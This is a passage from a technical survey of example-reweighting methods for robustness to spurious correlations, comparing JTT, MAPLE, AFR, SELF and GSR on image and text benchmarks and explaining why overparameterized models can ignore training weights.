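Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for MAPLE's lead over JTT. MAPLE's weights differ within groups as well as between them, while JTT upweights every error by the same factor. MAPLE also adjusts its weights using a long series of networks, rather than relying on a single first-round model as JTT does.

The learned group shares on CelebA are approximate. JTT's shares follow from the make-up of its error set and its λ of 50.

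| Group | Share of training set | Share of weight, JTT | Share of weight, MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 9% | 30% |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 19% | 20% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 64% | 30% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 8% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues point out that the best shares need not be equal. With MAPLE's weights, blond women get half of the weight on women and blond men get half of the weight on men, so gender no longer predicts hair colour. With JTT's weights, gender still predicts hair colour, because blond women get about 88% of the weight on women and blond men get about 30% of the weight on men.

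Images of blond men have, on average, about 23 times the weight of a typical image in the dataset. The paper also reports that the weights of individual images are around 30 for blond women and stay near 1 for other groups. "Blond women" is probably a mistake for "blond men", because if images of blond women had weights of 30 and all others had 1, blond women would have over 80% of the total weight.

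### Group shares or individual images

JTT's swap test on Waterbirds suggested that the particular images in the error set hardly matter once the group counts are right. MAPLE's results do not contradict this, because its group shares also differ from JTT's. On CelebA, that difference alone could explain much of MAPLE's lead.

Other experiments also suggest that group shares matter. *BARACK* (2022) predicts missing group labels and then trains with group DRO. It also tried replacing the predicted labels with true labels, some flipped at random to match the predicted labels' error rates. Worst-group accuracy was similar in most settings, so it made little difference which images had the wrong label.

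Jo and colleagues replaced the optimal-transport scores in POTER with distances to the nearest reference images, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. For waterbirds, the share of the weight on water backgrounds rose from 63% to 90% and the share on land backgrounds fell from 34% to 9%, which left the background a strong predictor of the label.

The best evidence for individual weights is that MAPLE beat group upweighting by 4.3 points on Waterbirds and 4.7 on CelebA. Group upweighting gives each group an equal share, which also removes the link between gender and hair colour, so that link can't explain the difference. Poor tuning of the baseline isn't an obvious explanation either, since Qiao and colleagues list 87.6% and 84.3% for group-balanced sampling in their table. But MAPLE also uses the validation images to learn its weights, while group upweighting uses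 only the training set.

Individual weights could plausibly help. Jo and colleagues found that an image of a waterbird in front of both land and water got more weight than one of a waterbird on open water, although both belong to the same group. The network may learn nearly as much from an image like that as from one of a waterbird on land.

A direct test would train three sets of networks with the same settings: one with MAPLE's learned weights, one with each image given the average weight of its group, and one with the learned weights shuffled at random within each group. If all three did equally well, only each group's share of the weight would matter. If the learned weights did better, the choice of images within groups would matter too. CelebA would suit this test better than Waterbirds because its smallest group has far more training images. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Jo and colleagues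 report such a test.

### Whether MAPLE used group labels

Qiao and colleagues class MAPLE as a method that uses validation group labels for more than tuning. The 2022 MAPLE paper doesn't quite support this for Waterbirds and CelebA, where the criterion was CVaR. CVaR needs no group labels, and Zhou and colleagues fixed its level at 20% without a search. The classification fits MAPLE's general framework better, since the framework also allows group DRO's worst-group loss as the criterion.

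The validation set does have group labels, however, according to the paper's appendix and the slides for a July 2022 talk, *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Domain Generalization*. Zhou and colleagues chose the settings for the weight updates on a coloured-digit dataset and reused them elsewhere. They chose the length of each training run by validation performance, but do not say whether that meant average or worst-group accuracy. Group labels were probably not used in the weight updates, but they may have influenced tuning, as they did for JTT. Readers could check this in the released code.

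It is also unclear which images formed the target set. The main text describes a random split of one dataset into training and validation sets, while the appendix refers to the standard validation sets. This matters for Waterbirds because its standard validation set is balanced across backgrounds. The worst fifth of that set is 240 images, enough to include all 133 of its waterbirds on land. A random sample of the training data as large as the whole standard set would have only about 14 waterbirds on land.

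A balanced target set can provide most of the benefit of group labels without the labels. When Jo and colleagues gave POTER the whole Waterbirds validation set without group labels and tuned it by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%.

This can't explain the CelebA result if MAPLE used the standard validation set there. That set has only 182 blond men among 19,867 faces, so they make up at most 5% of the worst fifth. Yet blond men received a fifth of the training weight. One possible reason is that non-blond women, who are common in the target set, also contradict the link between gender and hair colour. Reducing the loss on them may also increase the weight on training images of blond men.

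### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem says that suitable weights exist. It assumes unlimited data, a linear model with squared loss, and inputs that are an invertible linear mixture of core and spurious features. Every combination of label, core features and spurious features must also have a positive probability density. The weights are then

w = P(label, core) × P(spurious) / P(label, core, spurious).

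They make the spurious features independent of everything else, so the best linear model ignores them. (The proof also needs features centred on zero, or an intercept.)

In Waterbirds, the formula gives each waterbird on land a weight of 14.7, each landbird on water 5.2, each landbird on land 0.78 and each waterbird on water 0.27. If there were no waterbirds on land, the formula would divide by zero.

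The theorem also shows that MAPLE finds the ideal model, but only if that model scores strictly better on the criterion than any other. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier results that support it for invariance criteria with enough environments, but none for CVaR.

The second theorem concerns a finite target set. Let n be its size and |W| the number of candidate weightings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of the criterion for MAPLE's model exceeds the best value that any candidate weighting could achieve by at most

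ε + M √(2 ln(2|W|/δ) / n),

where ε is the error left by imperfect optimisation, and replacing one target example changes the criterion by at most M/n. The size of the network does not appear, so Zhou and colleagues argue that MAPLE should overfit less than methods that apply the criterion to the network's parameters.

The bound is very weak when every image has its own weight. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, Waterbirds would have 2^4,795 possible weightings. With the 1,199 images of the standard validation set, the square root in the bound would be about 2.4. For CVaR at 20%, M is five times the range of the loss, so the bound would allow an error about 12 times the largest possible loss. To bring the square root down to 0.1, the target set would need to be about 140 times the size of the training set.

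The bound also compares MAPLE only with other weightings of the same data. If a large network learned the same thing whatever the weights, the theorem would still hold but would not guarantee any improvement.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, bounded the expected gap between target loss and test loss without counting weightings, for methods that tune by gradient. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the target set and grows more slowly than the number of weight updates. It can also grow exponentially with the number of training steps between updates. They proved that penalising large weights and large network parameters makes the procedure more stable.

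*Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) likewise found in experiments that too many steps at either level caused overfitting and that a larger target set helped. El Khoury (2026) writes in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the generalisation of such two-level methods is much less understood than their algorithms.

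Overfitting to the target set is also a practical risk. Qiao and colleagues found that this happened easily on CelebA when they used the same images to learn the weights and to select the model, so they split the validation set in two. Zhou and colleagues describe only one held-out set.

### Training cost

JTT trains two networks, while MAPLE trains 50 on Waterbirds and 100 on CelebA before the final one. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in network counts, because each of MAPLE's runs is short and JTT's extra copies of hard examples lengthen its second round. With λ at 100, one epoch of that round covers about 30,000 Waterbirds images instead of 4,795. If MAPLE drops no images, its whole search on Waterbirds processes about as many images as JTT's 60-epoch first round plus 14 epochs of the second. On CelebA, the search processes about as many as JTT's one-epoch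 first round plus 19 epochs of the second.

Zhou and colleagues don't report running times for JTT, but they list the extra computation as a disadvantage of MAPLE in their slides. The search on CelebA used eight GPUs. Learning the weights with a smaller network can reduce the computation. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained with example weights learned using a ResNet-18 reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6%, almost the same as MAPLE's main result.

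## When large models ignore the weights

A model trained until it fits every example can end up the same whatever weights the examples had. Zhai, Dan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), using six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters, one per pixel, in three ways: with equal weights, with fixed weights that balance the groups, and with group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training. In all three runs, the training loss fell to zero and the parameters converged to the same point.

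### A case with two examples

A model with three parameters and two training examples is enough to show why. The first input is (1, 0, 1) with target 1, and the second is (0, 1, 1) with target −1. The model's prediction is the dot product of the input with the parameters θ, which start at (0, 0, 0). The loss is half the squared error.

Infinitely many settings of θ fit both examples exactly, including (1, −1, 0), (2, 0, −1) and (0, −2, 1). But each training step adds a multiple of the first input and a multiple of the second, so θ always has the form

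a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, b, a + b).

An exact fit then requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, whose only solution is a = 1, b = −1. Training therefore ends at (1, −1, 0) whether the weights are 1 to 1 or 100 to 1. The weights affect the size of the multiples at each step, but not which parameters training can reach.

The weights do change the path θ takes during training. With equal weights, θ moves in a straight line from zero to (1, −1, 0). With weights of 100 to 1, the model first fits the heavy example almost alone, which brings θ near (0.5, 0, 0.5) and raises the error on the light example from 1 to nearly 1.5. If the weights sum to one in both cases, fitting the light example takes more than 30 times as long as with equal weights.

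The starting point, by contrast, affects the end point. From (1, 1, −1), training ends at (2, 0, −1) with either set of weights.

### The theorem for linear models

Zhai and colleagues prove the general version for what they call generalised reweighting, where the weights can be fixed or can change at every step. Write qᵢ(t) for the weight of example i at step t and η for the learning rate. For a linear model with squared loss, each step is

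θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σᵢ qᵢ(t) (θ(t)·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others, and the training loss goes to zero, then θ converges to an exact fit that depends on the training data and the starting point but not on the weights. As in the small case, this is because the total change in θ is always a weighted sum of the inputs, and only one such sum gives an exact fit.

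The theorem assumes zero training loss. A second theorem guarantees this if every weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small enough. A tiny positive weight satisfies the first condition as well as a large one, although training may take far longer.

Linear independence requires at least as many parameters as examples, so small models can behave differently. The earlier toy case with birds had three examples and two features, and two examples had identical features but opposite labels. No parameters could fit both, so the weights determined the compromise between the two labels.

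### Wide networks and classification

For neural networks, Zhai and colleagues approximate a very wide network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output at the start of training. They can do this because the parameters of such a network barely move during training. They proved that networks trained with and without reweighting from the same initial parameters eventually make nearly the same prediction on any test input. The bound on the difference is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound takes a network 16 times as wide.

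This proof requires squared loss, a fully connected network and a smooth activation function. The ResNets in the earlier experiments are convolutional networks with a non-smooth activation, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Most classifiers also use the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters. They grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predicted class. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed this case for fixed weights and extended their study to weights optimised as part of the model. Zhai and colleagues proved that for any weights that settle at positive values, the direction converges to the max-margin classifier. This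 is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. ("Margin" here means that distance, not a difference in probabilities.)

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why large models can ignore the weights. A larger weight is like extra copies of an example, and copying a point does not move it closer to the boundary.

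The weights' effect can fade extremely slowly, however. Suppose two examples of length one are at right angles and have weights of 100 and 1, and define an example's score as its label times the model's output. After t steps of size one, each score is roughly ln(weight × t). The heavy example's score stays ahead by ln 100, or about 4.6, while both scores keep growing, so their ratio approaches one, as it would with equal weights. But the gap doesn't shrink to 10% of the smaller score until that score reaches 46, after about 10²⁰ steps. For this kind of model, the end point is a poor guide to the result of a training run of realistic length.

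### Fading weights in real networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of the weights can fade much sooner in practice. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

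On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models also gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the noise. Still, they suggest that a 256-fold weight mattered little by the end of training.

The timing varied between models. BERT, which researchers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. A ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, still showed some effect from the weights after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation, the effect disappeared. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded with training.

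Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied model size instead of training length. They weighted examples so that every group had the same total weight. On CelebA, the narrowest of their ResNets reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of pretrained image features. The best, with 90 combinations, reached 73.4%, but none that fitted every training image exceeded 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

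Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 images where the background misleads, whereas a model that relies on the bird has to memorise every image where the bird is hard to recognise, which may be many more. Upweighting the 240 images does not increase their number, so a model that can fit everything is no less likely to memorise them.

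The effect of class weights can fade in modern pretrained networks too. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 image network on CelebA and BERT on CivilComments until the training loss was close to zero. Upweighting the rarer class helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to no better than without balancing. JTT's gains on these datasets could fade in the same way, because they come largely from class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues trained about three times as long as usual on CelebA, and well-tuned early stopping appeared to limit the collapse.

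### Stopping before the weights fade

Early stopping works because the weights affect the order in which a model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With class weights, it had learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

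They reproduced this order in a simplified model with squared loss, where the features of each training example are free parameters. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, ordinary training takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the ratio is

√2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1).

For R = 100, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.3, and the resulting ratio never exceeds 1.42 for any R. Training reaches the same end point with and without weights. The theory describes learning on the training data, so it explains why weights matter for a period but does not predict test accuracy during that period.

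Fading weights may also be why JTT lost its advantage when Liu and colleagues tuned it by average accuracy, which favoured longer training.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but argue that it is not a general solution, because reweighting methods rarely beat ordinary training on real-world benchmarks even with early stopping. Some of those benchmarks use test data from new sources, where weighting can fail even if the weights keep their effect.

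### Regularisation strong enough to leave errors

An L2 penalty, which adds (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, can keep a model from fitting everything. The weights then determine which errors remain. In the two-example case, with weights that sum to one, training ends with these predictions:

| Weights | Penalty μ | First example (target 1) | Second example (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
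| 100 to 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

A weak regularisation penalty changes almost nothing. Zhai and colleagues proved a general version of this for wide networks with squared loss. If the regularised model's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary unregularised training by at most a constant times √ε. In their six-image experiment, the three methods still converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but their parameters remained different with a penalty of 10, which kept the training loss above zero.

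Their classification result is looser. It guarantees that the regularised network predicts the same class as a max-margin model only on inputs where the max-margin model is confident enough. Lowering the bound on training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the required confidence by only about a third, so the weights have more room to affect predictions.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty preserved some of the effect of example weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Dropout does not penalise large parameters, so it does not prevent the parameter growth that weakens this effect.

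### Zero weights and unfitted data

A weight of exactly zero removes an example from the training set. In the small case, if the second example has zero weight, training ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5), where the model predicts 0.5 for that example instead of −1.

Discarding data can work when weighting does not, because with fewer ordinary images left, relying on the background or on gender no longer saves the network much memorising. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, about ten points higher than their best model trained on weighted data.

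Discarding data is riskier without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it removed too many landbirds on water. Cutting the larger class less and sampling the smaller one more often did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Very small weights can have almost the same effect as zero weights in a training run of limited length. The tiny weights from the steeper margin formula are positive under the theorem, but images with such weights would have almost no influence over 100 epochs.

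Weights also keep their effect on data that the model cannot fit, which is one reason to refit only the final classifier on held-out images. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best weight for such a classifier with squared loss and two bell-shaped classes. Let p be the rare class's share of the data, r the ratio of the common class to the rare one, and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

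r + (r − 1) × δ / (2p − δ).

When the rare class makes up a fifth of the examples (p = 0.2) and the model has very few parameters, the weight that equalises the error rates is the usual 4. With one parameter for every five examples (δ = 0.2), it rises to 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, twice the rare class's share, no finite weight equalises the error rates. Weighting therefore has less effect even before the model is large enough to fit every example.

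### Losses with heavier tails

Changing the loss function can make weights matter even for a model that fits all its training data. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the score z grows, so a large weight amounts to a small shift in the score. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues replaced this tail with one that shrinks like 1/z^α. They proved that a linear classifier then converges to the direction that minimises

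Σᵢ wᵢ / zᵢ^α,

which depends on the weights. For two examples at right angles and α = 1, weights of 8 to 1 leave the scores in a ratio of 2 to 1, the cube root of the weights. This is also why, in their analysis of unbalanced classes, the best weight on the rare class grows with the cube of the imbalance.

The experiment tested the loss on 2% of CelebA with a ResNet-50 and ten random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of examples from each group. "Squared weights" are the squares of the usual group weights.

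| Training | Weights | Cross-entropy | Heavier-tailed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past a perfect fit | None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Past a perfect fit | Usual | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Past a perfect fit | Squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Stopped early | Usual | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Stopped early | Squared | 85.1% | 85.9% |

The weights made no useful difference with cross-entropy and long training. They did with the heavier-tailed loss, as the theory predicts, but early stopping helped more than changing the loss. A tuned version of the heavier-tailed loss reached 53.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy and 72.1% for cross-entropy on a group-balanced subset. The last figure varied a lot between runs.

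### What the theorem implies for learned weights

The theorem does not depend on how the weights are chosen. If learned weights settle at positive values and the model meets the other conditions, training ends where it would have ended with fixed weights or no weights. The theorem can therefore explain why fixed weights fail, but it gives no reason to expect learned weights to do better. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion for both fixed and changing weights.

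Learning the weights is also a problem when they don't affect the final model. In the two-example case, every pair of positive weights leads to (1, −1, 0), so they all give the same loss on any target set. A method that trained to completion and then differentiated the target loss with respect to the weights would get a gradient of zero. The one-step rule still gets a signal because it differentiates the loss after the next training step instead of at the end of training. The weights it finds can improve the path the model takes during training, but in this setting the improvement lasts only if training stops before the model fits all the training examples.

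Nonlinear networks may be less predictable. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) studies two-level problems where the inner model has many exact fits, and lists example reweighting as one. In experiments on a related problem, learning synthetic training examples, the result depended on whether the inner model restarted after each outer update or continued from its previous parameters. For a linear model with squared loss, the theorem rules out such a difference when only the weights change and the model fits every example.

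Several learned methods break the theorem's conditions. The one-step rule and MAPLE can set weights to zero, MAPLE's search trains each network only briefly, and Jain and colleagues' hard target set changes the data the classifier has to fit.

Zero weights can also be a disadvantage. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, studied methods that update the weights and the model together. When the weights changed much faster than the model, nearly all of them went to zero. In one regression example, the training data had two clusters, and only one matched the target set. An exact bilevel method spread the weight almost evenly over the matching cluster, while the joint method kept only a few points and estimated the parameters less accurately.

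The theorem suggests another possible reason why Jain and colleagues' margin weights had almost no effect. Even if the first-round margins produced very unequal weights, the effect of those weights could have disappeared by the end of training in a second network that fitted nearly every image. Comparing the two networks' predictions at several points during the second round would show whether the weights had an effect that later faded.

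## Fixed and learned weights on the last layer only

Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final linear classifier. This classifier turns the numbers that the rest of the network computes for an input (2,048 in a ResNet-50) into a score for each class. Example weights can have a lasting effect on such a small model, so it is useful for comparing fixed and learned weights. On four datasets, the best learned weights beat the best fixed formula by about four percentage points in worst-group accuracy, but most of that lead seems to come from group labels.

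### Why the last layer responds to weights

Refitting the last layer can only work if the features still contain what the classifier needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on the usual Waterbirds images, in which the type of bird matches the background 95% of the time. The model reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

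Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on validation images, with equal numbers from each group. It keeps every image from the smallest group, samples the same number from each other group, and averages the classifiers trained on ten such samples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

Example weights matter here partly because the last layer has few parameters. Weights stop mattering when a model can fit every example, but a tenth of the CelebA training set has 16,277 images, far more than the 2,048 features, so a linear classifier will usually get some of them wrong, and the weights influence which ones. A small model also overfits less. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, set aside 30% of the training data and applied group DRO to it. Retraining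 only the last layer gave 90.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, while retraining the whole network gave 79.8% and 78.3%.

On Waterbirds, the last layer alone could fit all of the about 500 images that DFR trains it on, so it needs regularisation. Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that pushes many of the classifier's coefficients to zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

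The retraining data also have to be images the network wasn't trained on. A network that has fitted its training images has almost no loss on them, and their features can differ from those of similar test images. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced sample from the training set instead of the validation set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 80.7%. The number of images can't explain this drop, because the training set has far more blond men than the validation set. When they left blond men out of feature training and used them only to refit the last layer, worst-group accuracy reached 89.0%.

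### Automatic Feature Reweighting

DFR needs to know each validation image's group. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replaced the group labels with a formula. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) trains a first-round model on 80% of the training set and records the probability p̂ᵢ that it gives the correct class on each of the remaining examples. It then refits the last layer on those examples with fixed weights

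wᵢ ∝ exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / n(yᵢ),

where n(yᵢ) is the number of held-out examples in the same class. Setting γ to zero gives plain class balancing, and raising it shifts weight towards examples that the first model got wrong. With two classes, p̂ᵢ is (1 + margin)/2, so apart from the class adjustment this is a margin rule. A penalty on moving the last layer away from its original parameters limits the change.

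Using held-out examples also removes the need to stop the first model early, because even a fully trained model's probabilities vary on new images.

This example uses a fifth of the Waterbirds training set with γ = 4 and assumes, for simplicity, that every image in a group has the same p̂.

| Group | Images | p̂ | Relative weight per image | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 27% |
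| Landbird on water | 37 | 0.40 | 9.0 | 13% |
| Waterbird on water | 211 | 0.90 | 4.1 | 33% |
| Waterbird on land | 11 | 0.20 | 66.7 | 28% |

With these weights, the background predicts little about the label, although the formula never used the background. But 11 images have over a quarter of the weight. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ² for weights that sum to one, these 959 images are equivalent to about 123 equally weighted ones. In the real experiment, with γ = 4.4, the four groups each had between 15% and 31% of the weight.

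AFR reached worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. This was better than JTT's published results on the first three datasets and slightly worse on CivilComments. AFR added 6% to ordinary training time, compared with 205% for JTT.

The shape of the formula made little difference. Two alternatives that also gave more weight to poorly predicted examples reached 89.3% and 89.1% on Waterbirds. The strength of the weighting, set by γ, mattered more. Without tuning, γ = 2 gave 76.2% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while γ = 8 gave 84.1% and 61.0%. Qiu and colleagues therefore tuned γ on a validation set with group labels, though on Waterbirds five labelled images were enough for nearly the full gain. DFR, which fitted its classifier to the same five images, did worse than ordinary training.

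On CelebA, a better weighting formula would not overcome the limits of the first model's predictions. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn those predictions and the class label into weights that balance the four groups. It failed because the predictions for blond men and blond women overlap too much, and there are far more blond women. When they balanced the weights using the true groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86%, about four points above AFR. The same limit applies to JTT, which also weights examples by a first model's predictions.

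AFR also did not help with data from a new source. On Camelyon slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, its average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 90.1% for ordinary training.

### SELF and selection by disagreement

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from LaBonte and colleagues, compares a fully trained model with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. It then fine-tunes the last layer on those examples, sampling the classes equally. In effect, the examples it leaves out get a fixed weight of zero. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so SELF needs class labels only for the examples it picks, sometimes as few as 20.

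LaBonte and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the retraining data from one half of the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, classes unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% |
| All examples, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss under the trained model | 92.6% | 83.0% | 72.2% |
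| Most disagreement (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| All examples, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |

SELF's 93.0% on Waterbirds is almost no evidence that choosing examples by disagreement helps, because class-balanced retraining on all of the same half of the validation set gives 92.6%. The validation set has balanced backgrounds, but the training set doesn't. When LaBonte and colleagues held out part of the training set instead, class-balanced retraining reached only 77.4%.

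The choice of examples mattered more on MultiNLI, where selecting by high loss and selecting by disagreement each beat random selection by over five points. On CelebA, the gain over random selection is uncertain because the results of random selection had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Choosing the examples with the highest loss worked poorly on CivilComments. In a version of the dataset with four groups instead of 16, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 80.5% for random selection and 79.1% for disagreement. After fine-tuning, the classifier still got fewer than 1% of the high-loss examples right, so they were too hard to fit without changing the features. LaBonte and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on this dataset fell during the first model's training. Early errors may therefore not reliably identify the groups that a fully trained model neglects,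 whereas disagreement only requires the two models to rely on the spurious feature to different degrees.

### Group-robust Sample Reweighting

Qiao and colleagues learn the weights instead. Their method, Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR), works as follows:

1. Train a network by ordinary training on 90% of the training set.
2. Give the other 10% equal weights and refit the last layer on them, with a penalty on large parameters.
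3. Measure the loss of each group on the target set, which is half of the group-labelled validation set. Put more emphasis on groups with a high loss, as group DRO does.
4. Estimate how each example's weight affects the emphasised target loss, and adjust the weights to lower it. Set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new weights, for 50 or 100 rounds in all. Use the other half of the validation set to choose the best classifier.

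The estimate in step 4 is an influence function, which predicts how a fitted model would change if one example had slightly more weight. At the last layer's optimum, the weighted gradients of the examples and the gradient of the penalty sum to zero. Raising the weight of example i by a small amount ε adds ε gᵢ to this sum, where gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss. Refitting then moves the parameters until the sum is zero again.

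The distance they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The parameters change by about −ε H⁻¹gᵢ, so the target loss changes by about

−ε (g_target · H⁻¹gᵢ).

The one-step rule in MAPLE leaves out H⁻¹ and uses g_target · gᵢ. This treats the parameters as if they moved equally easily in every direction.

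Leaving out the Hessian can move an example's weight in the wrong direction. Suppose the last layer has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5. Let the example's gradient be (3, 1) and the target gradient (1, −2). Their dot product is 3 − 2 = +1, so the one-step rule raises the example's weight. But if the weight rises by 0.1, refitting moves the parameters by −0.1 × (3/4, 1/0.5) = (−0.075, −0.2). This changes the target loss by −0.075 + 0.4 = +0.325, so the weight should go down. The example's gradient is larger for the first parameter, but refitting moves the second parameter further because its curvature is much lower.

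This calculation is exact for small changes in weight only if refitting reaches a unique optimum. The penalty guarantees a unique optimum for each set of weights, and different weights generally give different optima. The last layer's Hessian is also small enough to invert. All the rounds of reweighting took 5 to 15 minutes in total on a single graphics card, depending on the dataset.

Removing the Hessian lowered GSR's worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points on Waterbirds, 0.7 on CelebA, 3.8 on MultiNLI and 2.8 on CivilComments. Some of the drop on Waterbirds may have occurred because the weights had not moved far enough after 100 rounds, rather than because they moved in the wrong direction. Without the Hessian, average accuracy there was still 97.7%, close to the 98.1% of ordinary training. On a small dataset of coloured digits, GSR scored 91.2% with the Hessian and 91.1% without it.

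### Results on images and text

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Most figures are from the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, but the AFR figures are from Qiu and colleagues. "Last-layer group DRO" is the method of Nguyen and colleagues, fitted on half of the labelled validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
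| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 78.6 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| Last-layer group DRO | 90.9 | 88.5 | 77.4 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

The text results count against the idea that learned weights are better in general. Zhou and colleagues tested MAPLE on images, and Qiao and colleagues re-implemented it to run on MultiNLI and CivilComments as well. It roughly matched JTT on MultiNLI (72.7% against 72.6%) and fell well behind on CivilComments (64.1% against 69.3%). AFR's fixed formula did better than MAPLE on both. MAPLE's average is therefore higher than JTT's only because of the image datasets, where its scores match those Zhou and colleagues reported.

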